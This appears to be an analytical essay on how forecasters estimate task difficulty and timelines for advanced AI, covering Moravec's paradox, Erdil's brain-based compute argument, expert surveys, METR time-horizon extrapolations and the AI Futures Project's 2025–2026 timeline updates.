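Erdil (2024), then a researcher at Epoch AI, points out in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* that how long ago a skill evolved can't alone explain the pattern. Animals have communicated for a very long time, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. Erdil adds a second condition, that getting better at the skill must have helped animals survive and reproduce. Communication fits this condition poorly because being good at it is little use to an animal if the rest of its species is bad at it.

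This suggests that forecasters could use how much people vary at a task to estimate its difficulty before AI can do it at all. Evolution has left people with similar abilities at the skills it selected for most strongly, so nearly everyone walks well, but one mathematical researcher may easily be ten times as productive as another. Erdil therefore expects AI to automate a task earlier if the best people are much better at it than the typical person after the same amount of training. He offers this as one signal among many.

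In December 2024 he predicted that AI would automate mathematics, scientific reasoning, software engineering, digital art and much of senior management relatively early, and plumbing, surgery and car repair later. The results in mathematics and software since then fit his order well. But AI models were already improving quickly at both in 2024, so someone could have made the same prediction by following the trend, without knowing Moravec's work.

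### Which tasks people think of

AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* argues that nobody has ever tested the paradox, and that it seems true only because of the tasks researchers choose to discuss. Nobody writes papers about the many tasks that are easy for both people and computers, such as playing tic-tac-toe, and serious researchers mostly avoid the many that are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. Researchers are therefore left discussing the tasks on which people and machines differ.

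Suppose that half of 400 tasks are easy for people and half are easy for AI, with no connection between the two. Then 100 tasks are easy for both, 100 are hard for both, and 200 are easy for one and hard for the other. If researchers ignore 90 of the tasks that are easy for both and 90 of those that are hard for both, 220 remain. People find 110 of these easy, and 100 of those 110, or 91%, are hard for AI. The paradox that tasks easy for people are hard for AI then appears to hold, but only because of which tasks the researchers ignored.

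A forum post, *Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic*, similarly argues that a task's difficulty for people and its difficulty for computers are poorly aligned rather than opposite. Erdil thinks the two are related, because brains and artificial neural networks work in fundamentally similar ways, but that the peculiar set of abilities that evolution favored obscures the relationship.

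Computer vision is a good reason to be wary of using Moravec's paradox to predict when AI will master a task. People used to cite vision as something easy for humans and hard for machines. Then object recognition improved sharply around 2012, when researchers began training neural networks on graphics chips. AI as Normal Technology notes that most of the scientific ideas behind this dated from the 1980s, before Moravec's book was published. Robotics could see a similar jump.

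The essay also gives reasons to doubt that reasoning is easy for AI. The programs Moravec admired worked in closed settings with fixed rules, like chess or stacking blocks, and failed elsewhere. A chess program can learn from millions of games because the rules determine who won, but nobody can tell a program instantly and accurately which of a million legal arguments are good. The recent mathematical results don't settle this disagreement, because mathematics is abstract reasoning but a computer can also check its proofs.

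### Judging by resemblance

Another common approach is to assume that AI will next learn the tasks most similar to those it can already do. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) gives two examples of economists who went wrong by assuming this.

In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne published an influential estimate of which jobs computers could take over. They reasoned that a computer can do only what a programmer can write rules for, so it will do best where people can specify the problem and measure success. This described most software of the time, but within a decade neural networks were doing many tasks that nobody could have written rules for.

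Frey and Osborne were partly right about which tasks computers would do first. Erdil notes that a clear specification still matters, because developers can use it to train a model by trial and error. But Frey and Osborne's reason was wrong, and it would have misled anyone who used it to judge whether a computer could soon write an essay.

The second example is the view of AI systems as "prediction machines". From about 2012 to 2019, the most successful systems learned from labeled examples to predict labels for new ones, such as the name of an object in a photograph. Some economists concluded that AI would make prediction cheap and worked out the consequences. Few people would have expected, from the idea of cheap prediction, the systems that came next, which write text and make pictures.

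Erdil also reprints a 2016 table in which Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, listed what AI could and couldn't do. The table omits question answering, image generation, programming and mathematics, so a forecaster who extended each of its rows would have missed the abilities that mattered most nine years later.

These cases show that judging by resemblance can fail badly, but not how often it does, because Erdil chose cases where it had failed. They also come from a period when the field changed its main method twice. Judging by resemblance may work well as long as the method stays the same.

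### Erdil's argument from the brain

Erdil accepts that extrapolating from past progress often works well for tasks that AI can already do to some extent, such as tests on which a model gets a fair share of the answers right. It works poorly for tasks on which every model scores close to zero. A straight line through such scores could put success decades or centuries away, but test scores don't rise in straight lines. For these tasks, Erdil would estimate the difficulty directly from the computing the brain uses, the data available for training, and the cost of feedback on whether an attempt succeeded.

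The brain shows that a solution exists for any thinking task that people can do. Erdil lists four things that should together be enough to build a neural network that does the same task:

- about 10¹⁵ operations per second to run it, roughly what the brain does
- about 10²⁴ operations to train it, since a person lives for about a billion seconds by the age of 30
- a learning algorithm at least as good as the brain's
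- as much training data as a person gets in a lifetime.

AI developers already have the computing, and for most tasks they have the data. So what they lack must be the algorithm.

Erdil estimates limits on how hard the brain's learning algorithm is to find. The brain's connections hold about 100 terabytes of information, while the human genome holds about 400 megabytes. The genome is 250,000 times too small to specify the connections, so Erdil concludes that evolution must have found a learning algorithm that each brain uses to train itself. An algorithm that fits in a genome can't be very long. Erdil also uses thermodynamics to set an upper limit of about 10⁴⁵ on the number of useful operations evolution could have done to find it.

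He then puts a log-uniform prior on the computing needed to find the algorithm. The lower bound is everything AI developers have spent so far, which he estimates at between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ operations, and the upper bound is 10⁴⁵. The range from 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁵ spans 15 factors of ten. He expects the total to grow about a thousandfold by the end of the decade, which covers three of them, so the chance of finding the algorithm by then is 3/15, or 20%. Halving this to allow for errors in the model gives a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030.

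Erdil thinks the true figure should be well above 10%, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power. Epoch AI has also described him as publicly arguing that advanced AI is decades away. These views are compatible, since even a 20% chance by 2030 leaves an 80% chance of later or never.

### Testing the log-uniform assumption

The next table changes one assumption at a time, starting from the 20% estimate.

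| Assumption | Chance by 2030 |
|---|---|
| Erdil's calculation, starting from 10³⁰ | 20% |
| Start from 10²⁶ instead | 16% |
| Total computing grows a hundredfold, not a thousandfold | 13% |
| Upper bound of 10⁴¹ | 27% |
| Upper bound of 10⁵¹ | 14% |
| Half the probability within the first five factors of ten | 30% |
| No chance of success below 10³⁵ | 0% |

The bounds have little effect on the answer. A 10,000-fold error in how much compute developers have already used changes it by four percentage points. The bound of 10⁴¹ is roughly the one Davidson used.

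The bound of 10⁵¹ allows for the possibility that evolution was lucky. Erdil's limit assumes that a search as large as evolution's would succeed again. But as Shulman and Bostrom pointed out, we would find ourselves on a planet where intelligence evolved, no matter how rarely that happens. If evolution succeeded on only one suitable planet in a million, a typical search would need about a million times as much computing.

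The shape of the prior matters much more. Someone who thinks researchers can find shortcuts that evolution couldn't should put more weight on the first few factors of ten. Someone who thinks the brain's learning algorithm contains many separate tricks, each found only after a long search, might put almost none there. Erdil picks the log-uniform prior because he has no simple way to narrow the range. This is a sensible way to express ignorance, but it means the result of 10% to 20% mostly reflects that ignorance and a forecast of how fast computing will grow.

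The calculation also gives one date for all tasks. It leaves out data and the cost of feedback, which were supposed to show how tasks differ. Erdil uses data separately to predict the order, saying that AI will first match people at tasks where it has much more data than they do and the brain's algorithm has the smallest advantage. He gives no figures for individual tasks, so a forecaster couldn't use his argument to say how many years will separate scientific research from plumbing.

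### What the surveys predicted

In 2016 Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, asked 352 AI researchers when AI would reach each of 32 milestones. In 2022 she repeated the questions with about 740 researchers, most of whom had not taken the first survey. If we treat a later date as a judgement that the task is harder, we can check both the predicted dates and the predicted order of the milestones.

Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared the answers with what AI had done by June 2023. The 2016 dates looked very accurate. By his count, the experts had predicted six milestones too early and six too late, and they had predicted the exact year in which AI could write a high school history essay.

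The dates experts gave in 2022 were badly wrong. By June 2023, AI had reached nine of the milestones, all earlier than the experts had expected. They had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of being reached so soon. ChatGPT, which came out about three months after the survey ended, reached five that they had expected to take between four and ten years. They also predicted that AI would play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, but a program had already played that well in 2019.

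| Milestone | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | AI reached it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker at World Series level | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Beat the best people at Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Not by June 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well as the best people | 2021 | 2027 | Not by June 2023 |
| Write a high school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Write simple sorting programs in Python | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
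| Explain its moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
| Write a New York Times bestseller | 2046 | 2032 | Not by June 2023 |
| Prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 2066 | 2037 | Arguably 2026 |

Angry Birds, a video game in which players fire birds from a catapult, is the clearest case of the experts predicting success too early. In 2016 they were 90% sure that AI would beat the best players by 2023, but it did not. In 2022 they again expected it soon, before any other task on the list.

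### Did they get the order right?

For the 2022 survey, Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between when experts expected AI to do each task and when it did. The expected dates therefore accounted for at most about 4% of the variation in the actual dates.

Nobody seems to have published the same comparison for 2016, but Alexander's list allows a rough one. The experts expected 11 of the 32 milestones by the end of 2023, and by June of that year AI had reached five of those 11, or 45%. It had reached six of the 21 that they expected later, or 29%. The experts' order was a little better than chance, although with so few milestones the difference could easily be luck.

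In 2022, the experts gave so many milestones the same date that there is very little order to test. They predicted 2027, exactly five years away, for 16 of the 32 milestones, and 2032, exactly ten years away, for another six. The median prediction was 2027 both for the nine milestones that AI had reached by June 2023 and for the 23 that it hadn't.

Round numbers were common in 2016 too, when 15 milestones got a date exactly ten years away. Alexander suspects that many respondents were expressing a general feeling that a task was hard but possible, which they would turn into the same number of years whenever someone asked. The typical predicted date became three years later between the two surveys, but it would have become six years later if the experts had named the same number of years again. On Alexander's account, the 2016 experts did well partly because the moderately hard tasks happened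 to be solved about when they had guessed.

Both panels expected the last task to be proving theorems good enough for a top mathematics journal. The experts noticed progress between the surveys and brought their forecast forward by 29 years, more than for any other milestone. In May 2026, an OpenAI model's counterexample to the unit distance conjecture arguably met this standard, 40 years before the date forecast in 2016 and 11 years before the one forecast in 2022.

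Neglect may explain part of the mismatch, as it did for Erdős problems. AI companies have strong commercial reasons to build models that write and program, and almost none to build an Angry Birds champion. An expert could be right about how much work a task needs and still get the order wrong by misjudging which tasks companies would choose to work on. The surveys can't show whether experts misjudged the work needed or the companies' choices.

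The dates also change with the wording of the question, so they can't be precise estimates of difficulty. In Grace's 2016 survey, the median date was 2061 when the question was when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2138 when it was when they could do so for every occupation. In the latest survey, which 1,580 researchers answered in December 2024, the two dates were still 56 years apart, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

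The dates forecast for the 2023 survey's milestones are only now arriving. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that the 2,778 respondents gave several milestones at least a 50% chance of being reached by 2028, including building a payment-processing website from scratch. A model that can port half a million lines of code can probably build such a website already.

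### Forecasts with a deadline

Forecasts are easier to score when they state a probability and a deadline. In late 2021 Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI safety researchers who disagreed about how abruptly AI would improve, estimated the chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put it at about 8%, and Yudkowsky at at least 16%. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced models that had scored high enough for gold.

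The outcome favors Yudkowsky by a factor of about two, which is weak evidence about their wider disagreement. The fact that both thought gold unlikely is more striking. Each model solved five of the six problems and missed the one that was hardest for the human contestants, so human difficulty did indicate which problem AI would fail within a single contest, where the problems are of the same kind and get the same time.

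The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts who answer new questions every few months. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best AI score in 2026 on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14%. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that results on such tests have since outpaced most of the panel's near-term forecasts. Cotra's forecast of time horizons in January 2026 was also too low.

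The panel disagreed widely about harder problems. In 2025, one quarter of the experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave 30%, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). If the Navier–Stokes proof survives review, AI solved one about 14 years before that deadline. That would favor the more confident quarter by a factor of 2.7, the ratio of the two probabilities, but a single success can't show that a 30% forecast was unreasonable.

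Some of the panel's answers aren't ordinary probabilities. One question asked what share of the panelists would say in 2030 that AI had followed a scenario of rapid progress, and the average answer was 23%. The Forecasting Research Institute at first reported this as the chance of rapid progress, but corrected its report after a critic pointed out the mistake, according to a discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*. The two can differ because an expert might think rapid progress quite likely and still expect most of the panel to deny that it had happened.

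People who specialize in forecasting do somewhat better than Laplace's rule, a simple prediction rule. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, a website where thousands of people make forecasts and are scored on them. Their combined forecasts beat the rule both on AI and in general, but the advantage was about 30% smaller on the 56 questions about AI, possibly because those questions were harder.

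AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports on another survey, in which forecasters predicted 2025's AI test scores before the year began. Their combined forecast was about right, whereas other groups had been too cautious. They underestimated the growth in AI companies' revenue and overestimated how much the public would care about AI. Most of the tests already had scores to extrapolate from, and Erdil expects extrapolation to work in that situation.

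These forecasters disagreed widely about when human-level AI would arrive, with a median answer of 2030. Yet Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that those who expected it by 2030 predicted the 2025 results about as well as those who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance. Forecasters can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree by decades about when AI will do the tasks that no system can do yet, so predicting the scores well doesn't show whose view of those tasks is right.

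## From an estimate of difficulty to a date for advanced AI

We can write each of the two everyday arguments about difficulty as two premises and a conclusion. Neither argument works in that form. Forecasters have built stronger versions of both, and people who rely on these versions now give dates for advanced AI that differ by almost fifty years.

### "AI is very hard, so it is far off"

The argument for a distant date runs as follows:

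- Building general AI is very hard.
- Harder problems take longer to solve.
- Therefore general AI is far off.

People have worked on general AI since 1956, so it is certainly hard in the sense that it takes a lot of total effort. But the date it arrives depends on how much effort remains, which nobody knows. Harder problems tend to take longer when they get similar attention, but if effort grows, a problem that is a hundred times harder can take only four times as long.

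Even if both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because a problem can be one of the hardest anyone has tried and still be nearly solved. We count how long a problem takes from when work on it begins, but "far off" means far from today. The 11 ambitious technologies on Davidson's list took a median of 75 years, and 75 years after work on AI began in 1956 is 2031.

*Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* makes a stronger version of the argument, claiming that we probably still lack some important ideas about intelligence, on the scale of gradient descent, the method by which neural networks learn from their errors. It argues that hiring more researchers barely speeds up the search for such ideas, because finding them takes rare thinkers and many of them depend on earlier ones. The essay puts the median date for AGI around 2075, with a 3% to 10% chance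 in the next 10 to 15 years. Its author says they have almost no idea how much more understanding AGI requires.

The essay suggests modeling the wait with a mixture of Erlang distributions. An Erlang distribution describes the total time for several memoryless steps, done one after another. If each missing idea takes ten years on average, the chance of finding them all within ten years is 63% with one idea missing, 26% with two, 8% with three and 0.4% with five. The forecast therefore depends heavily on the number of missing ideas, which we can't determine from a chart of AI progress.

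Carl Shulman argues, by contrast, that rapid growth in computing power raises the chance of reaching AGI in any given year. AI developers are increasing their computing power about four times as fast as they did for most of the field's history, so they are passing through the possible requirements for AGI unusually quickly. According to the essay, this argument works only if developers are scaling up everything AGI requires, and the supply of original thinking about intelligence has grown much less than computing power.

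The disagreement is partly about whether AI can do that thinking itself. The mathematical results of 2026 show that AI systems can find some new ideas, at least where a computer can check them. If AI systems cut the average time to find each missing idea from ten years to two, the chance of finding five within a decade would rise from 0.4% to 56%.

### "Hard tasks fell quickly, so the rest will too"

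The argument for an early date has the same form:

- AI has quickly mastered many tasks that people thought were very hard.
- The remaining tasks are hard in the same way.
- Therefore AI will soon master them too.

There is plenty of evidence that AI has mastered some tasks quickly, even allowing for unannounced failures. It is much harder to show that the remaining tasks resemble those.

Anthropic is the most prominent company to have predicted an early date. In March 2025 it told the White House that it expected "powerful AI", meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, gave this about a 6% chance in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in late 2025.

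The Redwood essay also describes a version of the argument that its author has some sympathy for. In eighteen months, AI systems had gone from basically unable to do software engineering on their own to decent at it, so another eighteen months at that rate might be enough to automate the whole job. But the author expected a large gap between doing well on the available tests and automating engineering inside an AI company, and thought closing it would probably take at least a year and plausibly a few.

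Software progress has since outpaced the trend that Redwood Research used. That trend implied a 50% time horizon of 16 hours at the end of 2026, but METR estimated in May that Claude Mythos Preview's was already at least 16 hours. Even so, human researchers still controlled Anthropic's research in the autumn, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The early-2027 prediction can still come true, and the Redwood essay proposes judging it in July 2027.

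### The progress paradox

*The AI Progress Paradox*, a 2023 essay, gives a general reason to distrust the argument for an early date. With some problems, we can't see the later difficulties until we have solved the earlier ones, so progress can make the remaining work look larger.

Self-driving cars are its main example. Engineers can't put a car on the road to learn how it handles windblown trash until it can stay in its lane, and it can't cover enough miles to encounter many fire engines until it can handle trash. Apparently nobody had expected people to disable the cars by putting traffic cones on their hoods. One car drove into a construction site and stopped in wet concrete. Sixteen years after a promising 2007 competition, and after millions of driverless miles, the cars still weren't ready for general use.

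An early estimate could be far too low if finishing parts of a project reveals new ones. Suppose a project seems to have ten parts, but each finished part reveals an average of 0.5 new ones. The project then has 10 + 5 + 2.5 + …, or 20 parts. If the average is 0.9, it has 100 parts, and if the average is one or more, it never ends. A forecaster who has watched several parts get finished can estimate this average and correct for it. The discovery of new parts is therefore a reason to lengthen a naive estimate, by an amount that depends on the project's record so far.

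The essay expected general AI to take decades. It described the AI successes of its time as tasks that a qualified person could do in a few minutes without background or revision, and it cautioned against assuming that models would soon do long creative work. Models passed that limit in software and mathematics after about three years. The essay had allowed for such surprises, since a particular task may turn out not to need general intelligence, as happened with chess.

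### Extending a trend to a required level

Forecasters can replace "very hard" with a number. They choose a measure of AI capability, estimate the level that a milestone requires, and extend the trend until it reaches that level. If they use METR's time horizon, the wait is

d × log₂(R/H),

where H is the current horizon, R is the required horizon and d is the doubling time.

Suppose the horizon is 16 hours and the milestone requires 2,000 hours, about a working year. That is a 125-fold increase, or about 7 doublings. The table shows the wait in months for this requirement and for requirements ten times smaller and ten times larger. In the last column, the first doubling takes 4 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before.

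| Required horizon | Doublings | 4-month doubling time | 7-month doubling time | Shrinking doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 hours | 3.6 | 15 | 26 | 13 |
| 2,000 hours | 7.0 | 28 | 49 | 21 |
| 20,000 hours | 10.3 | 41 | 72 | 26 |

A tenfold error in the requirement moves the date by 13 months if the horizon doubles every 4 months, and by 23 months if it doubles every 7. For the 2,000-hour requirement, using a doubling time of 7 months instead of 4 makes the date 21 months later. A forecaster who is unsure of both numbers may therefore learn more from a better estimate of the doubling time than from a better estimate of difficulty.

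If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the requirement matters even less. The doubling times, 4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + …, add up to 40 months, so the horizon would pass every finite length within that time.

The date also depends on the required success rate. Naam puts the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 4 hours. Reaching 2,000 hours from 4 takes about two more doublings than reaching it from 16, which adds 8 months at the faster pace.

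### The forecast behind AI 2027

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research during 2027. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) supplied the supporting calculations. Its milestone was a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at an AI company can do, much faster and more cheaply.

Nikola Jurkovic and Eli Lifland both started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months, but they disagreed about the horizon required. Jurkovic thought a month and a half would be enough. Lifland thought the horizon would need to be ten years on METR's tasks, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years. He expected ten years on that scale to correspond to about six months of real work by the best people, because real work is harder for AI than METR's tests.

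If each doubling takes 4.5 months and a working year is 2,000 hours, Jurkovic's requirement would be met in 45 months, in December 2028, and Lifland's in 73 months, in April 2031. Yet this method gave both of them a median of 2027, partly because each put a probability of at least 40% on doubling times shrinking, and partly because they assumed that AI would speed up AI research. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the waits fall to 29 and 37 months, so an 80-fold disagreement about difficulty changes the date by only eight months.

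The forecast is therefore sensitive to assumptions about acceleration that could hardly be tested with the data available in early 2025. Lifland changed the model in May 2025 after feedback, and its median moved from 2027 to 2029. His overall forecast, which allowed for factors outside the model, stayed at 2030.

### What moved the dates

At the end of 2025, the AI Futures Project published a new model whose dates were about three years later than before. According to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, said that progress had been somewhat slower than in the scenario and that his own forecast was now around 2030. The model's main milestone is the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

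Three months later, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. He had shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He had also cut the required 80% horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

We can estimate how much each change contributed by assuming the 80% horizon was one hour at the time. The wait is then 69 months with the old numbers, 60 with only the lower requirement, 50 with only the shorter doubling time, and 44 with both. The full model gives earlier dates because it also includes AI speeding up research, but this simple version suggests that the shorter doubling time mattered about twice as much as the lower requirement.

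Kokotajlo's estimate of the difficulty fell as work advanced, the opposite of what the progress paradox would suggest. It makes sense to revise the estimate after seeing what a model with a known horizon can do in practice. But one impressive model then brings the date forward in two ways, by steepening the trend and by lowering the level the trend has to reach.

By August the project's forecasters had become less happy with the method. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write that it is unclear which horizon, if any finite one, corresponds to an Automated Coder. They prefer to use coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so they assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially.

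Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2 and the required uplift at 20, with the excess over 1 doubling every 5 months. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. Raising the requirement to 32, the full model's middle value, adds less than four months. Uncertainty about the starting uplift now affects the date more. If the true uplift were 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, the date would be spring 2030. If it were 4, the average in an Anthropic staff survey from April, the date would be September 2027.

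Lifland and colleagues combined this method with two others, one based on time horizons and the other on AI companies' revenue. In August, Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland still saw a 10% chance that it would come after October 2070.

### When the trend fails

A trend in AI capability depends on the resources put into AI development. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) expect training compute and the number of human researchers to grow more slowly. If the doubling time rose from 4 months to 8 after the first year, going from 16 hours to 2,000 hours would take 44 months instead of 28.

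Companies may also decide to slow down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a voluntary slowdown across the industry, and The Indian Express reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him. A six-month halt in training would delay a milestone by roughly six months, however hard the milestone is to reach. The AI Futures forecasts assume no deliberate slowdown, so they estimate when a milestone could arrive if companies went as fast as they could.

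METR may also be measuring the trend on the wrong tasks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50% horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks that are cheap and easy to check than on METR's tasks. Its author had expected a factor of four. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, the horizon is a half to a third as long as on METR's. If the horizon doubles every 4 months, the horizon on these internal tasks is about two years behind the horizon on the easily checked ones.

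Naam finds a much larger gap for real research. At an 80% success rate, he puts the horizon at about 9 minutes for work inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for unclear or impossible tasks. Estimates based on METR's trend are 41 and 33 times as long. Closing a 33-fold gap takes five doublings, or only 20 months at METR's pace, but OpenAI's horizon has been growing more slowly.

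Finally, advanced AI may need an ability that no trend measures. *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* argues that language models don't rework their concepts to fit new situations as people do, and that they need far more data than people to learn a new concept. Developers train models mainly on tasks that are short, easy to score and well documented, so test scores could keep rising while such a weakness remained. Without a steady measure of progress on the missing ability, forecasters have no trend to extend. The essay also warns against assuming that an ability has been achieved once someone publishes a limited version of it.

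Lifland and Jurkovic tried to allow for unmeasured abilities with a second method. They began with the date when AI would master a set of AI research tasks, then added the months needed to close each remaining gap. One gap was working without feedback such as ready-made tests, for which the median estimate was 3 months for Jurkovic, 6 for Lifland and about 18 for two professional forecasters. Most of the gap estimates were much less rigorous than the estimate of the time horizon. At the 2024 pace of progress, the medians for all the gaps total about 33 months for Jurkovic, 43 for Lifland and 75 for the professional forecasters. Disagreement about difficulty matters a good deal here, because the gaps add up and no measured trend limits the guesses.

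### Knowing what is coming but not when

In *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute distinguish easy predictions from hard ones. They are confident that smarter-than-human AI is possible and would be lethal, but they think nobody can say when it will be built.

They take as their model the physicist Leo Szilard, who worked out that nuclear chain reactions were possible and warned the American government about nuclear weapons in 1939. He was right that the technology would work, but he couldn't have predicted that the first bomb would be ready for testing in six years, because he didn't know how much engineering it would take.

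People close to a solution can also misjudge how soon it will come. Wilbur Wright, in a low mood, predicted that powered flight would take a thousand years. Two years later, the New York Times estimated one to ten million years, and the Wright brothers flew a little over two months after that. The newspaper made a version of the argument from difficulty, using evolution's slow progress toward wings to judge how long engineers would need.

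These examples show that exact dates are unreliable, but a forecaster may still be able to give a useful range. Even "probably between 3 and 15 years" would have helped someone planning in 1939. The technology also came quickly in these cases, whereas predictions about self-driving cars mostly erred by expecting the technology too soon.

Yudkowsky and Soares also point to Metaculus, where the community's median date for the first truly general AI fell from 2049 in 2021 to 2037 in 2022 and 2033 in 2023. Changes that large suggest that the early forecasts contained little information. But over the next three years the date moved by only about a year. Metaculus' list of AGI questions from July 2026 has a median of October 2032 for the first general AI system.

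### The forecasts of November 2026

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, has changed AI forecasts more than any other evidence this year. Four researchers spent 11 weeks inside the company. They estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). They were confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

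Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much, according to *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (Mother Jones, 2026).

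Five days later the AI Futures Project changed its forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expect the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. Lifland's median had been about 2030. This milestone arrives roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The forecasters also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

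The change came mostly from the speed of AI progress, which Lifland and colleagues calculate was 1.7 times its historical rate. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of such a speedup by November. They then kept only the simulations that matched the speedup, and the median date in those was February 2027. But a model that gave the speedup such a low chance may be wrong, and if it is, the few simulations that match are a poor guide to what comes next. The forecasters call their search for the model's mistake highly preliminary.

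Several simpler extrapolations in the same update give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. They are less independent than they appear, because many rely on METR's estimate or on figures that Anthropic's staff reported about themselves.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, at first largely endorsed METR's findings but later came to doubt them. He thinks much of the acceleration may come from more computing power for experiments, an explanation METR didn't rule out. One model of AI research predicts a pace 1.24 times normal if that computing power reaches twice its usual level, even with no extra help from AI.

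Tadepalli also doubts the reported productivity gains. Anthropic staff said in informal polls that AI made them about 12 times as productive. He calculates that if the gain were even sevenfold, the company would be better off firing 98% of its researchers than giving up its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers about a similar trade-off, they typically said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount. That implies that AI makes them about 1.3 times as productive and speeds up overall progress by only 10% to 12%.

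His most important objection concerns obstacles that might remain after AI research is automated. METR's report is evidence about how fast AI is learning to do AI research, but not about whether the difficulty of collecting data from other fields will hold AI back.

### Difficulty, speed and definitions

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives much later dates. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, the median date for AGI is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. Both dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. The median expert gives that an 80% chance, so the experts' answers imply only about a 40% chance (half of 80%) of AGI by 2050.

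| Forecast | Made | Milestone | Date or chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI that can replace the best AI researchers | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | June 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 |
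| *Views on when AGI comes* | Undated | AI that can discover and build things as humanity does | About 2075 |

The forecast dates differ partly because the forecasts define advanced AI differently. The Forecasting Research Institute's AGI has to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, while a Superhuman AI Researcher needs to be good at only one kind of work. Someone could expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 and the institute's AGI in 2050 without contradiction. The Metaculus and institute forecasts also predate METR's report, so some of the difference may disappear when those forecasters next update.

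In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi disagrees a little with the AI Futures Project about the same milestone. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 a little below 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. He thinks the new forecasts have moved in the right direction, but that people should have seen much of this months earlier from what Anthropic and OpenAI had already published. He also notes that slight differences in assumed acceleration can greatly change the forecast date.

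Tadepalli's disagreement is about both speed and difficulty, and their effects on the date multiply. If a milestone needs three more years of progress at the historical rate, it arrives in about 21 months at 1.7 times that rate and in about 33 months at 1.1 times. If it needs thirty years of such progress, the same two rates give about 18 and 27 years. Measuring the acceleration more precisely would therefore nearly settle the date for someone who knew that three years of work remained, but it would help much less if they didn't know whether the remaining work was three years or thirty.
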